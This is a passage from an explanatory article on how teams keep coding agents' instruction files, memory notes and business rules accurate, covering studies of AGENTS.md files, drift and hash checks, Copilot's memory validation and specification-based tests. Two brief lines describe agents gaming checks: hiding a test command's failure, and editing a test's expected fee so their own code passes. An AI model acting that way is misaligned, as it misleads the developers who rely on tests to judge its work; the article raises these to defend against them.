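| Developers' file, 138 project tasks | 2.4% higher | About 19% higher |

None of these differences in success was distinguishable from chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The extra cost arose because agents followed the files' instructions and therefore ran more tests and read more code. For example, they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The effect on cost is not settled, because an earlier study that Vasilopoulos cites associated AGENTS.md files with a 29% lower median running time.

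*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 55.6% of its tasks with the full context file and 53.3% without it, while Codex CLI solved 56.9% with it and 58.8% without it. Khatri estimates that a study of this size would miss a true difference of 30 percentage points 43% of the time, so it can't rule out a moderate effect.

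Mohammadi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a correct standard greatly improved the agents' choices. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Khatri, like Gloaguen and colleagues, counted a task as solved if its tests passed, and such tests often don't check conventions. An instruction file can therefore make the code much better or worse without affecting the success rate.

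Gloaguen and colleagues advise maintainers to include only instructions that the README doesn't already give, such as unusual conventions. Maintainers could start by cutting repository overviews, which didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner and contain paths that can go stale. A shorter file probably won't make agents more successful, since length had no significant effect, but it leaves less to maintain and fewer references that can go stale.

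Some lines can save time without affecting success. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per run instead of 3.67 and finished in 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This is an exploratory result from five tasks. If someone later made the suite faster, the same warning could keep agents from running tests they should run.

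### Automatic checks

The reference checker that Treude and Baltes used can run in continuous integration, the automated checks that a project runs on each change. It uses an ordinary search command and needs no language model. In their sample, it raised fewer than one flag per repository, so reviewing the flags takes little time, even though some are false alarms. They also suggest that a language model could look up the new name in the version history and propose a correction, but they didn't test this.

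Mehtiyev and colleagues propose similar safeguards for agent software, also without evaluating them. The software could flag missing paths when it loads an instruction file, and agents could treat "no tests ran" as a failure. The shell's `pipefail` option would preserve a test command's failure status when its output is piped through `tail`, although an agent could still hide the error in other ways. A script can find a missing path, but someone still has to judge whether it's a mistake and, if so, whether the instruction file or the code is right.

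Vasilopoulos's drift detector compares commits instead of names, using a list that links each part of the system to its source files. At the start of a session, a script checks recent commits and adds a warning to the agent's context if source files changed but the matching specification didn't. He doesn't report how often the warnings were right or whether agents acted on them. False alarms seem likely, because many code changes don't affect the specification. A trivial edit to the specification would presumably silence a justified warning.

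Hashes can detect changes more precisely. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of text, and in practice any change to the text gives a different hash. If a note stores the hash of the code it describes, a script can later check whether that code has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a knowledge map with such a hash, but only as an example from its author's own systems.

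The amount of text each hash covers greatly affects how many claims are flagged unnecessarily. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) used seven generated test repositories, each with 96 behaviours that an agent had checked against reference code. In a new version of the reference, some values and logic had changed and some content was missing. The agent had to decide which of its earlier claims still held, which the change affected and which it could no longer settle. Checking for changes to whole files flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours, although the changes affected only about 17.

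EA-Graph ties each claim in its notes to the function or table entry behind it. In all seven repositories, agents using Claude Haiku judged old claims better with these notes than with ordinary prose notes or no notes. Agents using Claude Sonnet made no mistakes with these notes, but they often made none without them, so the comparison was inconclusive. The study doesn't show whether agents went on to write better code.

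In the payment example, suppose version 3 of the specification changed the rounding rule, but nobody updated the fee function or the wiki page. Most of these checks would miss the outdated page.

| Check | What it compares | Result for the wiki page |
|---|---|---|
| Reference checker | Names on the page with names in the code | No alarm, because the rule names no code |
| Drift detector | Changes to the code with changes to the page | No alarm, because the code hasn't changed |
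| Hash of the fee function | The function when someone last checked the page and now | No alarm, because the function is the same |
| Hash of the rounding clause | The clause when someone last checked the page and now | Alarm, because version 3 changed it |

Checking the page against the code finds no error because both are outdated and agree with each other. Only a comparison with the specification reveals the error. Someone has to link the page to the relevant clause, and the script needs access to the specification. The script flags any change to the clause, even a corrected typo, so a person still has to read the clause and decide whether the rule on the page is wrong.

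### Labels and expiry dates

Labels can show where a rule comes from and when to stop using it. The wiki page might begin with "Describes version 2 of the payment specification. Owner: payments team. Do not use after version 3 takes effect." Evidence that such labels help coding agents is limited. Visible dates didn't prevent many of the errors in the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues.

The label also has to be in the text the model receives. Loading and search can both strip it, so the version number needs to be in ordinary text close to the rule.

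Keeping labels accurate on 500 pages would take a company about 167 hours a year if it reviewed each page twice a year, at ten minutes per review. It could instead review only the pages that describe binding rules and mark the rest as unmaintained.

Recording a note's source doesn't keep the note current. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits a one-line note based on a record from day 31. A new record replaces that record on day 68, but the note stays the same, and the agent has to make a decision on day 79. The note's link to the original record is still correct. If the agent requests the source, the archive returns both the old record and its replacement, but the agent can make only a limited number of requests and may use them all on other notes.

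### Notes that the agent checks before use

The memory system in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, includes such a check. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) explains that agents store each fact with citations to the code that supports it. For example, a note that the API version must match in three files cites a line in each.

When a new session starts, the system adds recent notes to the prompt, with instructions to check the cited lines before using a note. If the code contradicts the note, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the cited lines support the note and the note is useful, the agent stores it again, which renews its date. GitHub found no significant delay from the extra file reads.

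To test its memory system, GitHub planted false notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the notes, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without. That difference reflects the whole memory system, not just the checks on the notes.

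The planted notes contradicted the code, but a wrong business rule may match it. If a fee function follows an outdated rule that rounds exact halves up, a note that states the rule and cites the function will pass the check every time. The agent may then renew the note, which makes the rule look recent.

Copilot's notes also expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's (2026) announcement of the public preview. In the payment example, an agent saved "Fees: round up" on 10 March, four days before the fix that made the workaround unnecessary. With a 28-day limit, the note would last until 7 April, 24 days after the fix, and longer if an agent renewed it. Correct notes can expire too, and agents then have to relearn the same facts. It is better to give a workaround its own end date, since the people who agree on the workaround often know what they are waiting for.

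Many memory systems seem to lack a separate validation step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found 87 works that address validation, most of them only indirectly, through how they filter search results. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests memory systems on the histories of real repositories. Memory helped agents find and edit the right code, but it also led to failures, mainly because agents reused notes without reassessing whether they applied. Agents also needed far fewer steps with full records of earlier sessions than with memory systems, apparently because the systems' condensed notes leave out how the work was done.

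### Agents that name their sources

Agents could also record which source each rule came from. Mohammadi and colleagues propose a log in which the agent lists, before each edit, the facts it relies on and the version of each source. With an entry such as "rounds exact halves up; payments wiki, version 2", a reviewer of the fee function would know where to look. The proposal is untested, and someone would still have to verify each entry because it is only the agent's own claim.

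There is better evidence for having agents report conflicts. When given Xu and Wu's sentence, both agents reported conflicts in every run, and the researchers suggest that teams use these reports to correct their instruction files. Someone has to read the reports and act on them. A report alone doesn't protect the code, since an agent can report a conflict and still follow the outdated file.

### Turning requirements into tests

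A test can state a business rule in a form that a computer checks on every change. Three payments are enough to distinguish the specification from the other rounding rules in the example. Amounts are in cents:

```python
# Payment specification, version 3, rounding clause
# Owner: payments team
@pytest.mark.parametrize("payment, fee", [(100, 2), (140, 4), (170, 4)])
def test_fee_rounding(payment, fee):
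    assert fee_in_cents(payment) == fee
```

The wiki rule fails for $1.00, and rounding every fraction up fails for both $1.00 and $1.70. The $1.40 payment catches code that always rounds exact halves down. The test works equally well whether the error came from an old wiki page, a chat message or a bad guess.

An agent can also learn the rule from a test before it writes any code. Mohammadi and colleagues had to hide the tests from the agents in their experiments with missing facts, because the expected values would have revealed the numbers they had removed. Similarly, an agent that opens the rounding test learns that the fee on $1.00 is 2 cents, even if its search never returns the specification.

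Some indirect evidence suggests that tests help. Existing tests exposed most of Codex CLI's rewrites in Xu and Wu's experiment, and Cuadron and Gupta's agents repaired more mistakes when they learned that verification had failed. Neither study compared agents with and without tests based on a specification, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Someone who understands the clause has to choose the payments and calculate the fees. This takes a few minutes for one rounding rule but much longer for a specification with hundreds of clauses. The team should also require the specification's owner to approve changes to these tests. Otherwise, an agent that follows the wiki may change the expected fee from 2 cents to 3 and make its own code pass.

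The tests can become outdated too. If version 4 changes the rounding rule, the version 3 test will reject correct new code, but the failure at least shows developers that the two disagree. If nobody updates the code, the old test will keep passing, so the test also needs a link to the clause and an alert when the clause changes.

A linter, a program that checks code without running it, can enforce some coding conventions in a similar way. For example, it can reject new `print()` calls, so the ban on them no longer depends on a line in AGENTS.md. If a convention requires log messages to be useful to support staff, a person still has to judge whether they are.
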